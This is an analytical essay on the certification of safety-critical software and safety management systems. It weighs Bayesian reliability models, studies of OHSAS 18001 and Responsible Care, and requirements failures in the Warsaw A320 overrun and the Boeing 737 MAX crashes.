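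Let *p* be the probability that the software has no faults that could cause a failure of the kind that matters, and let *q* be the chance that it fails on any one demand if it does have such faults. Fault-free software always survives, and faulty software survives *n* demands with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. So:

P(survive *n* demands) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose the probability that the software is fault-free, *p*, is 0.9, and the probability that faulty software fails on any one demand, *q*, is 10⁻⁴. The chance of surviving 1,000 demands is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.905, or about 0.99. Faulty software would almost certainly fail within 100,000 demands, so the chance of surviving that many is about 0.90, and it never falls below *p* however many demands follow.

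An ordinary failure rate behaves very differently. In this example, the chance of failure on the first demand is 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁵. The table compares the model with software that is known to fail on one demand in 100,000:

| Demands | Survival if every demand carries a 10⁻⁵ chance of failure | Survival if *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
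| 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.90 |

Software with a constant failure rate will eventually fail if people use it for long enough. In the model, most of the uncertainty is about whether the software is fault-free, and fault-free software never fails. This fits aviation's requirement well, because regulators want certain failures never to happen in the whole life of an aircraft type. If they could be more than 99% sure that the software was fault-free, they could expect no failures in that time without having to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

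### Relying on software in stages

Regulators would also want some protection in case the software does have faults. A record of flights without failures can provide it, but testing before certification might include only 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion.

Rushby and his colleagues argue that regulators initially need enough confidence for only perhaps the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying, rather than for all those flights. If those months pass without a failure, the record supports confidence in a longer period with a larger fleet, and so on.

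Suppose that *p*, the probability that the software is fault-free, is 0.9 and that 1,000 test flights have passed without a failure. Nobody knows *q*, the failure rate per flight if the software does have a fault, so a cautious regulator assumes the worst value for the next 1,000 flights. That value is about one failure in 1,400 flights, which is low enough for the tests to have missed the fault and high enough for it to cause a failure soon. Even then, the chance of another 1,000 flights without failure is about 97%, or 99.7% if *p* is 0.99. An observer with no prior opinion, using Littlewood and Strigini's earlier method, would put it at only 50%. The difference comes from the evidence that the software was probably fault-free before testing, so in this model a good process makes a large, quantifiable contribution.

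If the second 1,000 flights also pass without a failure, the regulator can repeat the calculation for the next 2,000. Passengers on those flights still face the risk that a fault will appear, and the method depends on crews and airlines reporting failures reliably. If the manufacturer changes the software, some or all of the earlier experience may no longer apply.

The hardest part is finding evidence for *p*. Rushby and his colleagues suggest asking certifiers, for example, how many of 100 systems that met a particular group of DO-178C objectives might ever fail because of a flawed low-level requirement. They also suggest counting systems that have been in use without such a failure. They admit that certifiers may be overconfident and that a system that has not failed may have a fault nobody has triggered. Their 2014 paper proposes this work but does not report results.

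Still, a high *p* is much easier to justify than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. By the formula for past successes, eight fault-free products in a row would support a *p* of 0.9 for a ninth similar product. But if flight software mostly fails because of improper requirements, as Rushby reports, evidence that code matches its requirements supports a high *p* only for coding mistakes, and the chance that the aircraft never suffers a software-related disaster could be much lower.

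### The dispute over software failure rates

Some engineers think it is a mistake to talk about software failure rates at all. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue against the usual model, in which each run of a program is like a coin toss with a fixed chance of failure.

They give the example of a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works correctly 65,535 times, then the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. By the formula above, that failure-free period would support a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour at 95% confidence. They also doubt that running a million copies for one hour each is as informative as running one copy for a million hours, because faults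 of this kind may take a long time to appear.

In their 2022 reply, Littlewood and Strigini call the calendar example a textbook mistake, because anyone testing software that depends on the date should use a proper sample of all the dates on which it will run. In 1997, in work for the European Space Agency, they had explained how to deal with programs that remember earlier inputs, and there are more general models that do not assume a constant chance of failure. They think the simple model is reasonable for reactor protection systems, because a year or more may pass between demands, so one is unlikely to affect the next.

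They are right that these examples show bad sampling, which is a reason to test more carefully. But careful sampling is difficult, as Littlewood's own work with Ladkin shows. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as those in the operating history, and that someone must have detected every failure. They consider a customer who wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times what the table requires at 95% confidence. They cannot see how the customer could show that the future inputs would match. In another case they describe, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

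The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that the coin-toss model may be justified for some software, such as a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the model is often unsuitable, that nobody can demonstrate aviation's target failure rates before an aircraft enters service, and that some critical systems may still have met them.

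They disagree about what to do when testing can't show that the target has been met. Daniels and Tudor want developers to use formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, backed by testing. They cite a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which engineers looked for 48 planted errors in six automotive functions. Human reviewers, users of an existing tool and users of a formal tool from D-RisQ, Tudor's company, all found all 48. The D-RisQ tool also revealed an error that nobody had planted, and cut the time needed by 60% to 80%. This is good evidence that the tool saves effort. But because every method found all the planted errors, the trial provides little evidence about whether formal methods leave fewer dangerous faults in a product.

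Daniels and Tudor also argue that nearly 30 years of service have shown that meeting the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C is sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a statistical argument but gives no statistics. To support it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most aircraft systems achieved a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and that the standard was the reason. They could then estimate the chance that the next system built to the standard would achieve it too. Littlewood and Strigini expect that this estimate would still leave too high a chance of a catastrophe during an aircraft type's lifetime, but testing and experience in service could reduce that chance.

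Littlewood and Strigini make the stronger argument. If 30 years of flying can support confidence in the next aircraft, it is reasonable to ask how much, and any answer is a probability. But Daniels and Tudor are right that a precise-looking rate can mislead people who don't check its assumptions, and Redmill and Thomas say this happens with SILs.

Regulators can avoid some of this dispute by limiting how much credit they give to software. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000, however well its developers had worked. The 1996 edition of the British defence standard 00-56 also limited how low a failure rate could be claimed for each SIL. If designers could not claim enough risk reduction for a single function, they had to add a second one.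 These caps were matters of judgement too, and software could still fail more often than its owner claimed, even when the claim was within the cap. But the caps gave designers a reason to add a separate safeguard, such as the spring-loaded valve on the reactor, instead of claiming a higher SIL for the program.

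## Whether certified organisations are safer because of certification

Air crashes involving software are too rare to show whether a particular standard prevented any. Workplace injuries are far more common, and thousands of workplaces are certified for how they manage safety. Researchers can therefore compare certified with uncertified organisations over many years, before and after certification, which nobody managed to do for aircraft software or Windows.

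### How certified firms can look safer when certification does nothing

Suppose a region has 200 factories of equal size. Half are careful and have two injuries a year each, and half are careless and have six. Certification doesn't change how any of them work, but it appeals more to careful managers. Eighty of the careful factories get certified, but only 20 of the careless ones do.

| | Careful factories | Careless factories | Average injuries per factory |
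|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 80 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Not certified | 20 | 80 | 5.2 |

The certified factories have 46% fewer injuries, but that difference is entirely a selection effect, and the treatment effect is zero. A buyer could still use the certificate to find a safer supplier, but a government that required all 200 factories to get one would not prevent any injuries.

Comparing injuries before and after certification can separate the two effects. In this example, the certified factories averaged 2.8 injuries both before and after. If certification had cut their injuries by a fifth, their average would have fallen to 2.24 while the others stayed at 5.2. Economists call this comparison of the two groups' changes "difference-in-differences". It removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend they share. It doesn't account for something else that changes in one group at the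 time of certification, such as the arrival of a new manager who both applies for the certificate and repairs the machines.

Selection can also hide a real benefit, for example if customers press the most dangerous factories to get certified.

### OHSAS 18001 in the United States and Denmark

OHSAS 18001, published in 1999, was for years the main international standard for managing health and safety at work. ISO 45001 has since replaced it. To be certified, a company must show an outside auditor that it has identified hazards, assessed the risks, and set up and measured controls. In *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification company LRQA, Martin Cottam, chair of the international committee for these standards, points out that certification requires no particular level of safety. A site with many injuries can pass if its management system meets the requirements.

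*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) provides the most encouraging evidence. It combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with the injury figures that American workplaces must report when the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys them. Cottam says ten certification companies supplied details of just over 1,300 certificates. But the research focused on roughly 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022). This may be because the Bureau surveys only a sample of workplaces each year.

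The selection effect was strong. Cottam, describing an early version of the study, reports that each additional injury or illness at a site lowered its odds of getting certified within two years by 21%. Each additional case severe enough to involve lost time lowered them by 36%.

Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how their injuries changed. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

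This is good evidence that such standards benefit organisations, but a new manager or owner could have caused both the certificate and the improvement. BSI, which sells certification, overstates the finding by calling it conclusive proof. The injury figures also come from the employers. Certified employers might discourage workers from reporting small injuries, which would exaggerate the benefit, or keep better records, which would hide some of it. Severe injuries are harder to leave out, but the estimate for the most severe cases is imprecise, according to LRQA's interview.

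A larger Danish study, however, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study also found no fall in reportable accidents overall.

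In Denmark, workplaces that adopted certification started with 0.86 times the severe accident risk of other workplaces. After three years, the estimate was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.97. A 20% reduction would have lowered it to about 0.69, which is below that interval. The starting figure is also uncertain, so the study may have missed a modest benefit, but a reduction as large as 20% is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

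The certification date may be the wrong point for a before-and-after comparison, however. A company has to set up its management system before an auditor can approve it, so some of the 14% gap could come from improvements made in preparation. Dyreborg and colleagues say they can't distinguish this from selection. Records from five or six years before certification would help to separate the two. If the gap already existed then, safer workplaces were choosing to certify. If it opened during the preparations, wanting a certificate probably made workplaces safer, even though the certificate added nothing afterwards.

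Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022), a team that overlaps with Dyreborg's, surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces and found that the certified ones did more of every kind of safety work the survey covered. This could be because certification led them to do more, or because workplaces that already did more were more likely to get certified.

### Smaller studies from Iran and Spain

Ghahramani and Summala (2017), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate*, followed six Iranian manufacturers from 1999 to 2009. Three obtained certificates, and only one of those improved clearly:

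| Certified company | Injuries per 100 workers a year, before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Certification can't explain all of even the first company's improvement, because its rate had already fallen from 20.3 in 1999 to 15.9 in 2001, before it was certified in 2002. Across all six companies, certification had no significant effect.

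This is weak evidence against the American result, because six companies are too few to reveal a 20% change. The second company's rate varied between 1.6 and 8.8 from year to year, so a 20% cut, from 4.1 to 3.3, would not have been noticeable. Ghahramani and Summala also suspect that some departments did not report injuries to the safety office, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification.

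In Spain, the selection effect was the opposite of the American one. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a government survey of 5,147 firms and found that certificates were more common in industries with more accidents, such as construction and metalworking. Certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents than uncertified firms (54 per 1,000 employees against 62) but about 13 times the rate of fatal ones (0.59 against 0.05).

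The fatality figures are probably weak evidence, though they look alarming. The averages appear to weight every firm equally regardless of size, so a single death in a certified firm with two employees would account for almost half of the certified group's rate. The survey also covers only one period, so it can't show whether any firm became safer or more dangerous after certification.

*OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) is more favourable to certification. It studied 211 publicly listed American manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification, and improved more in companies whose operations were complex and had little slack. But a listed company may have certified only some of its sites. Cottam raises this problem about earlier research, and the site-level American study avoids it.

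Certification to a quality standard may also make organisations slightly safer. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues mention a 2010 study by Levine and Toffel of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, in which injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard. If that is right, part of the safety benefit of certification may come from writing procedures down and following them, whatever the standard covers.

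### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

The American chemical industry offers evidence closer to the kind of accident that process standards aim to prevent. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, and public trust in the industry fell. At the end of the decade the industry's main trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme that all members had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, covering safety, pollution and emergency planning, but set no targets for results.

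For years the members assessed themselves. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 member plants to ask nine questions about policies the plants had promised to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. It used emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly.

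This selection effect makes members look bad, but it doesn't explain why they failed to catch up. King and Lenox think that some companies joined for the reputation and did little of the required work, since the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply. They also consider the more innocent possibility that members reported their early emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. Members did reduce their pollution, along with the rest of the industry, whose toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half.

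King and Lenox did not study accidents, which they thought too rare to say much about a company's performance.

### Responsible Care and accidents

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) uses data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Plants in the Responsible Care programme had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined whether Responsible Care caused the higher rate or whether more dangerous plants had joined.

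The study used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a company joins Responsible Care but has no other connection with its accidents. The variable was the share of a company's toxic air emissions that consisted of "hazardous air pollutants", which federal law required companies to control. A company that already had to cut these pollutants would pay little extra to meet Responsible Care's pollution rules, so it had more reason to join for the publicity.

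In a simplified version of the method, two groups of plants are equally dangerous, but because of the pollution law, 60% of the first group join Responsible Care and only 40% of the second do. If the first group then has 0.2 fewer accidents per 100 plants, the extra 20 plants per 100 that joined must account for the whole difference, so joining prevents one accident per 100 plants that join (0.2 ÷ 0.2). The actual study used a more elaborate model with the same logic.

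The weak point is the assumption that the two groups are equally dangerous. A company that emits more hazardous pollutants may also handle different chemicals. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that filtering or burning off gases is a separate job from guarding machines or preventing a build-up of pressure. They also adjust for how polluting each plant is. But the method magnifies any remaining connection between pollution and accident risk. In the example, a difference of 0.1 accidents between the groups would change the estimated effect by 0.5.

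By this method, membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. For accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes, the reduction was 86%. These estimates were significant only at the 10% level, and the slides contain a stronger reason for doubt:

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members, if they had not joined (model) |
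|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 |
| Process or code-related accidents | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 |

Process and code-related accidents are a subset of all accidents, so without the programme members couldn't have had 6.70 of them but only 4.31 accidents in total. At least one of those figures must be wrong. The model also requires member plants to have been almost four times as dangerous as other plants before any benefit from the programme.

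Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched member plants with similar non-members, and estimated that the programme prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This is a reduction of about 29%, from an estimated 2.25 without the programme to the actual 1.59. This estimate is much easier to believe, although matching can only account for differences that the researchers measured.

### When outside audits became compulsory

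From 2005 the trade association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor. Li and colleagues compared accidents at member and non-member plants before and after the change, using records for 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010. They found that the requirement had no significant effect on accidents, whether or not they adjusted for companies choosing to join.

The study covered only 150 accidents, though. Its main estimate is that outside audits increased accidents by 0.09 per 100 plants a year, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 0.44 to an increase of 0.62. Members averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year, so the finding of no significant effect is compatible with outside audits having cut accidents by about half or raised them by about three quarters.

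Li and colleagues also applied a model much like Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to the later years, and found that membership itself no longer had a significant effect on accidents. They suggest that Responsible Care worked mainly in its early years, or that other companies had caught up. But the pollution ratio that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used as an instrument did not predict who joined in this sample, so it may never have been as good an instrument as it seemed. Errors in the later data may also have affected the result. The ratio is a share, so it should lie between 0 and 1, but its standard deviation among non-members is 12.8, which means some entries are probably wrong.

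The three studies can be reconciled. King and Lenox measured pollution, which is expensive to reduce, whereas preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and legal claims. A company might therefore follow the safety codes and neglect the pollution code. By the time outside audits arrived, the easy safety improvements may already have been made. This account is plausible, but the accident data are too thin to confirm it, and they are almost as consistent with Responsible Care never having had any effect on accidents.

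### Process maturity and severe software defects

Software defects are also common enough to count. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2012) analyses 7,545 defects from projects at one large software company. Defects were less likely to be severe when the development process was more mature, meaning better defined, measured and controlled. This suggests that mature processes don't just remove the easy mistakes and leave the serious ones behind. The benefit was greater for large or complex systems.

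All the projects came from one company, so the result can't be due to careful companies choosing better processes than careless ones. But a company that improves its process over several years may also gain better tools and more experienced programmers, which could account for some of the change. Also, a defect that is severe for a customer doesn't necessarily endanger anyone.

The benefit of a mature process was smaller when the requirements were unclear or incomplete. Rushby traced essentially all failures of flight software to faulty requirements, so a mature process may help least with the mistakes most likely to cause an accident.

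### Sanctions, audits and harms that managers can see

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs explicit penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose own inspection body twice passed its findings about a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who credits this arrangement with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of penalties.

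Studies of government inspections give better support. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) found that inspections that led to a fine prevented injuries at American manufacturing sites with fewer than 250 workers. The effects were largest for injuries from exertion, which the government's safety rules did not cover. Fines seem to have made managers pay more attention to safety in general, rather than just correct the violations inspectors found. A systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found that enforcement works more consistently than other approaches, though with smaller effects.

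Li and colleagues also report that fines reduced accidents at chemical plants. They estimate that a fine of average size was followed by about 0.37 fewer accidents per 100 plants the next year, a drop of roughly half from the usual rate. This probably overstates the benefit. An accident can prompt an inspection that leads to a fine, and accidents were so rare that a plant that had just had one would usually get through the next year without another, even if it wasn't fined.

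The evidence for outside audits is more mixed. Injuries fell after audited certification in the United States but not in Denmark. Li and colleagues cite their earlier work with Michael Delgado, which found that Responsible Care members cut their pollution after outside audits became compulsory. They infer that audits help where companies had been neglecting a code, and add little where companies already had reasons to comply. But plants report their emissions every year, so researchers can detect a moderate change in pollution. They would miss a similar change in safety with only 150 accidents to study, so audits may have improved safety as much as they cut pollution.

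Certification therefore seems most likely to change outcomes when a company loses something by failing and the harm is frequent enough for managers to tell whether they are reducing it. The first condition may require an outside auditor, but the Danish results suggest that an auditor alone is not enough.

### From injuries to disasters

The evidence that certification improves safety is weaker for more severe harms. The American estimate was imprecise for the most severe injuries, and severe accidents in Denmark did not fall further after certification. Neither study of accidents under Responsible Care found a significant effect on fatal accidents.

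The problem is much greater for disasters. Researchers might follow 300 certified chemical plants, about as many sites as in the American study, for five years. If each plant had a one in 1,000 chance of a major explosion in any year, they would expect one or two explosions. If certification had doubled the risk, they would expect three, but three or more would happen by chance about one time in five even if the risk had not changed. Over the same five years, they could easily confirm a 20% fall in ordinary injuries.

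Whether the fall in injuries would be reassuring depends on its cause. Gloves, handrails and machine guards prevent many injuries but don't make an explosion less likely. Closer attention from managers might prevent both. The American researchers did not establish how certification changed the work, and Cottam calls this an important gap. Ghahramani and Summala mention a large explosion at an Esso plant, which other researchers have cited as evidence that a safety management system does not guarantee protection against severe accidents.

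Some frequent events, such as gas leaks on oil platforms, make better substitutes because they can develop into the disaster. This is a good reason to count process accidents separately, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran did. The software equivalent would be requirements faults that could have caused harm but were caught in time or happened to do no damage. A company could halve its ordinary coding errors without reducing the number of these faults.

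## Which dangerous faults a compliance check misses

Requirements faults are mistakes in what engineers ask software to do. An assessor can easily miss them because the code does what the requirements specify, as in the reactor controller whose temperature limit was too high for start-up. A compliance check can also miss faults that the standard covers, if a company has produced the right documents without doing the work properly. Stricter assessors could reduce poor work but could do little about wrong requirements, so it matters how often accidents begin with the requirements.

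### How often the requirements are at fault

HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on failures of industrial control systems, includes a 1995 analysis of incidents by cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the 34 incidents, and that changes made after the system entered service caused another 20%.

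*Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of American aviation software engineers and managers, conducted for the FAA. Of the 292 people whose answers were analysed, 28% had worked on a DO-178B-compliant system with a software-related error that led to a service bulletin (a manufacturer's notice to operators) or an airworthiness directive (a regulator's order to fix something). These respondents named 146 causes.

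Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* is the widest collection. It sorts 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, over half of them in spacecraft.

| Collection | What it counts | Requirements | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 34 incidents with industrial control systems | 44% (inadequate specification) | 15% (includes design) |
| Hayhurst and colleagues | 146 causes of errors in DO-178B-compliant systems | 47% | 24% (another 22% were design errors) |
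| Prokop | 55 software incidents, mostly in aerospace | 40% (missing code) | 18% |

These percentages are rough. HSE published its cases to show that obvious defects could have been prevented, so the cases may not be typical. Several of Hayhurst's respondents may have described the same error. Prokop's abstract gives 16% for programming mistakes, but her table lists ten, which is 18%. She counted code as missing if adding it could have prevented the incident, and that is easy to judge in hindsight. In 2007, for example, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether the requirements should have covered the date line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the problem.

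Ladkin's compendium of computer-related incidents with commercial aircraft seems consistent with these collections. Daniels writes, without giving a count, that in most of the compendium's incidents the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in some circumstance that nobody had foreseen.

The FAA survey fits less well with Rushby's report that essentially all flight-software failures come from requirements and none from programming errors, because coding errors made up about a quarter of the causes in the survey. Both could be right if coding errors in certified software usually lead to a repair notice rather than an accident. Prokop's list is consistent with this explanation. Of its seven entries about aircraft that crashed or malfunctioned in flight, she attributes six to missing code and none to a programming mistake.

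A high share of requirements faults is consistent with the standards working. Suppose a project starts with 50 dangerous requirements faults and 50 dangerous coding faults, and the standard removes 45 of the coding faults but none of the requirements faults. The share of requirements faults then rises from 50% to 91%, even though the software has become much safer. If DO-178B is as good at making code match its requirements as its supporters believe, most of the remaining accidents should begin with the requirements.

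### Warsaw

In the 1993 runway overrun at Warsaw, the A320's software interlock worked as specified. It was meant to prevent reverse thrust in flight, which can bring down an aircraft. To determine whether the aircraft had landed, the computer checked for weight on both main landing-gear legs or, in the case of the spoilers, for spinning wheels.

The engineers had assumed that an aircraft would meet one of these conditions almost as soon as it landed. But the crew were expecting a crosswind and touched down on one side first, and the wheels were slow to spin up on the wet runway. Until one of the conditions was met, the computer treated the aircraft as still flying.

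Testing the code against this requirement would not have helped. A tester could have simulated an aircraft with weight on only one leg, seen that reverse thrust stayed locked, and recorded a pass.

The mistake lay in the safety assessment, where engineers ask what happens if a function acts when it shouldn't or fails to act when it should. The aviation industry published its main guides to this work, ARP4754 and ARP4761, in 1996, three years after the accident. An engineer following them might have asked what would happen if the interlock stayed locked on the runway. But the engineer would still have had to think of a landing where one side touches down first on a wet surface, or the manufacturer would have had to test one.

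### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing chose to follow the newer edition of the guides, ARP4754A, when it developed the 737 MAX. The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which could move the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down. In two crashes, MCAS did this in response to a faulty sensor. The first aircraft crashed near Jakarta 12 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people, and the second crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

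Daniels argued in the mailing-list discussion *Correctness by Construction* (2020) that there was no evidence that the MCAS software had failed to meet its requirements. Boeing's engineers seemed to have considered only a single activation, but MCAS could activate repeatedly until the stabilizer was fully nose-down.

The most detailed review of the certification is JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It reports that Boeing's hazard assessment relied on four assumptions about how crews would act. One, which Boeing took from FAA guidance, was that a pilot who felt high control forces would immediately re-trim the aircraft or otherwise relieve those forces. Neither crew in the two accidents responded that way.

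Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then modified it during development to act at low speed as well. JATR describes its evolution from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". According to MSDN Magazine, each activation could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, but the documents submitted to the FAA gave 0.6. JATR found that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard assessment as the design changed or adequately reviewed its assumptions.

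Prokop classifies the MAX as an "unknown-unknown", meaning nobody could have discovered the problem beforehand with reasonable effort. This is hard to reconcile with JATR's findings, because updating a hazard assessment after a major design change is ordinary work. Boeing also knew that such updates could go wrong. *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes* (DeSalvo and Fogarty, 2016) reported on research Boeing had done for the FAA. It came out in December 2016, three months before the FAA certified the MAX, and listed inadequate analysis of the impact of changes as one of four root causes of requirements problems. The research was not about the MAX, so it doesn't show that anyone on that programme ignored a specific warning.

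The FAA might have caught the error, but it had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees and did not know enough about MCAS to judge it independently. JATR also heard that some of those employees faced undue pressure. The FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS because someone had removed it from the draft crew manual.

The FAA's rule for modified aircraft lets a manufacturer concentrate on the parts it has changed. The rule was followed correctly for the MAX, but it did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes would interact across the whole aircraft. JATR also found the documentation so fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance, so the MAX is a less certain example of a compliant but dangerous aircraft than people often suggest.

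### What the companion standards cover

Defenders of DO-178C reply that it was never meant to catch mistakes like these. ARP4754A covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, ARP4761 covers safety assessment, and DO-178C applies once the software has its requirements. So the Warsaw and MAX accidents aren't evidence that DO-178C or its earlier editions failed at their intended task.

That is a good defence of DO-178C but a weaker one of the certification system. Passengers depend on the whole set of standards, and the companion guides are also mostly about process. JATR found areas where Boeing could have met ARP4754A's objectives more robustly, so the way Boeing applied the guide may be to blame. But DeSalvo and Fogarty thought ARP4754A itself needed improvement for highly integrated systems. They based this on eight real scenarios and questionnaires to specialists. Their view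 is informed opinion and doesn't show whether companies that follow the guide closely make fewer requirements faults.

There are also gaps between the standards. Suppose engineers give some software a modest level because they expect the crew to recover if it fails, and a simulator session later shows that crews often don't. A contributor to *Correctness by Construction* said he knew of no rule requiring anyone to feed that result back into the safety analysis and reconsider the level.

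DO-178B did give safety engineers one way to review programmers' decisions. Programmers often have to make decisions that nobody specified, such as having the reactor controller ignore a sensor it has flagged as faulty. Under the standard, these are "derived requirements", which developers must identify and submit to a system safety assessment. A safety engineer reviewing the sensor decision might ask what happens when all three sensors are flagged.

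In the FAA survey, only 9% of respondents said they did exactly this. The most common practice, at 40%, was to trace the new requirement to a loosely related higher-level one, which makes the paperwork look complete. Another 14.5% did not identify derived requirements at all. Yet 22.6% said a derived requirement had led to a safety-related change in a system's design. This is fairly strong evidence that the step is useful and that many companies were not following it as written.

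### Documents written for inspectors

Fusani and Lami work at a research institute in Pisa that assesses companies against railway, automotive and other standards. In *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), they write that managers tend to see conformance as a way to add commercial value to the product. Engineers have so many documents to produce that they often write them late, "to show to inspectors", instead of using them in the next stage of the work.

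Engineers can use a hazard analysis to change a design if they write the analysis first. If they write it afterwards, an assessor may find it just as complete, but it won't make the product safer. The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish "safety work", which is what an organisation does in the name of safety, from "the safety of work", which is the actual protection of people from harm. An assessor mostly sees safety work, as the auditors of the Nimrod safety case did.

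Confidentiality agreements prevent Fusani and Lami from giving much detail. They list six problems from their assessments, including one in which people interpreted the lowest railway safety level differently and treated safety-related software as if only its quality mattered. They say only one of the six involved a product that was declared conformant and then proved unfit for safe use. They don't say how common late documents are.

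In the FAA survey, 40% of respondents said they produced at least some data only for certification and did not use it in development. Hayhurst and colleagues treated this figure cautiously, because many of the fuller explanations suggested that respondents had misunderstood the rules. The answers about traceability, which means tracking each requirement through to the code and tests, also give reason for caution. About 23% said they did this only for certification, yet all but two of them also said they used it to check coverage of the requirements or to work out the effects of changes.

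The survey also asked what companies would do if DO-178B did not require certain activities. Almost 73% of respondents said their companies would do as much quality assurance as now, or nearly as much. So companies probably don't do this work just for show, but the standard may not add much to it. By contrast, about 71% of those with Level A experience said their companies would do substantially less MC/DC, the coverage testing that Level A software requires, or none. If the standard makes these companies' software safer than it would otherwise be, MC/DC is one of the likelier reasons.

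### The survey behind the National Research Council's figures

This makes it important to know whether MC/DC finds dangerous errors. In the FAA survey, 59% of respondents rarely found errors with MC/DC and 12% never did. A footnote in the National Research Council's report makes these figures seem to come from the C-130J study.

Another 25% of respondents found errors occasionally and 4% frequently. Of the 116 people who had found any errors with MC/DC, 21 said some were safety-critical. Some of the 21 may have been describing the same error, and a few others thought different kinds of coverage testing would have found these errors anyway. One respondent wrote that the errors were rare but the hardest to find. A test that rarely finds anything could still be worth its cost for software that can bring down an aircraft, so the Council's figures alone make MC/DC look less useful than the full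 survey does.

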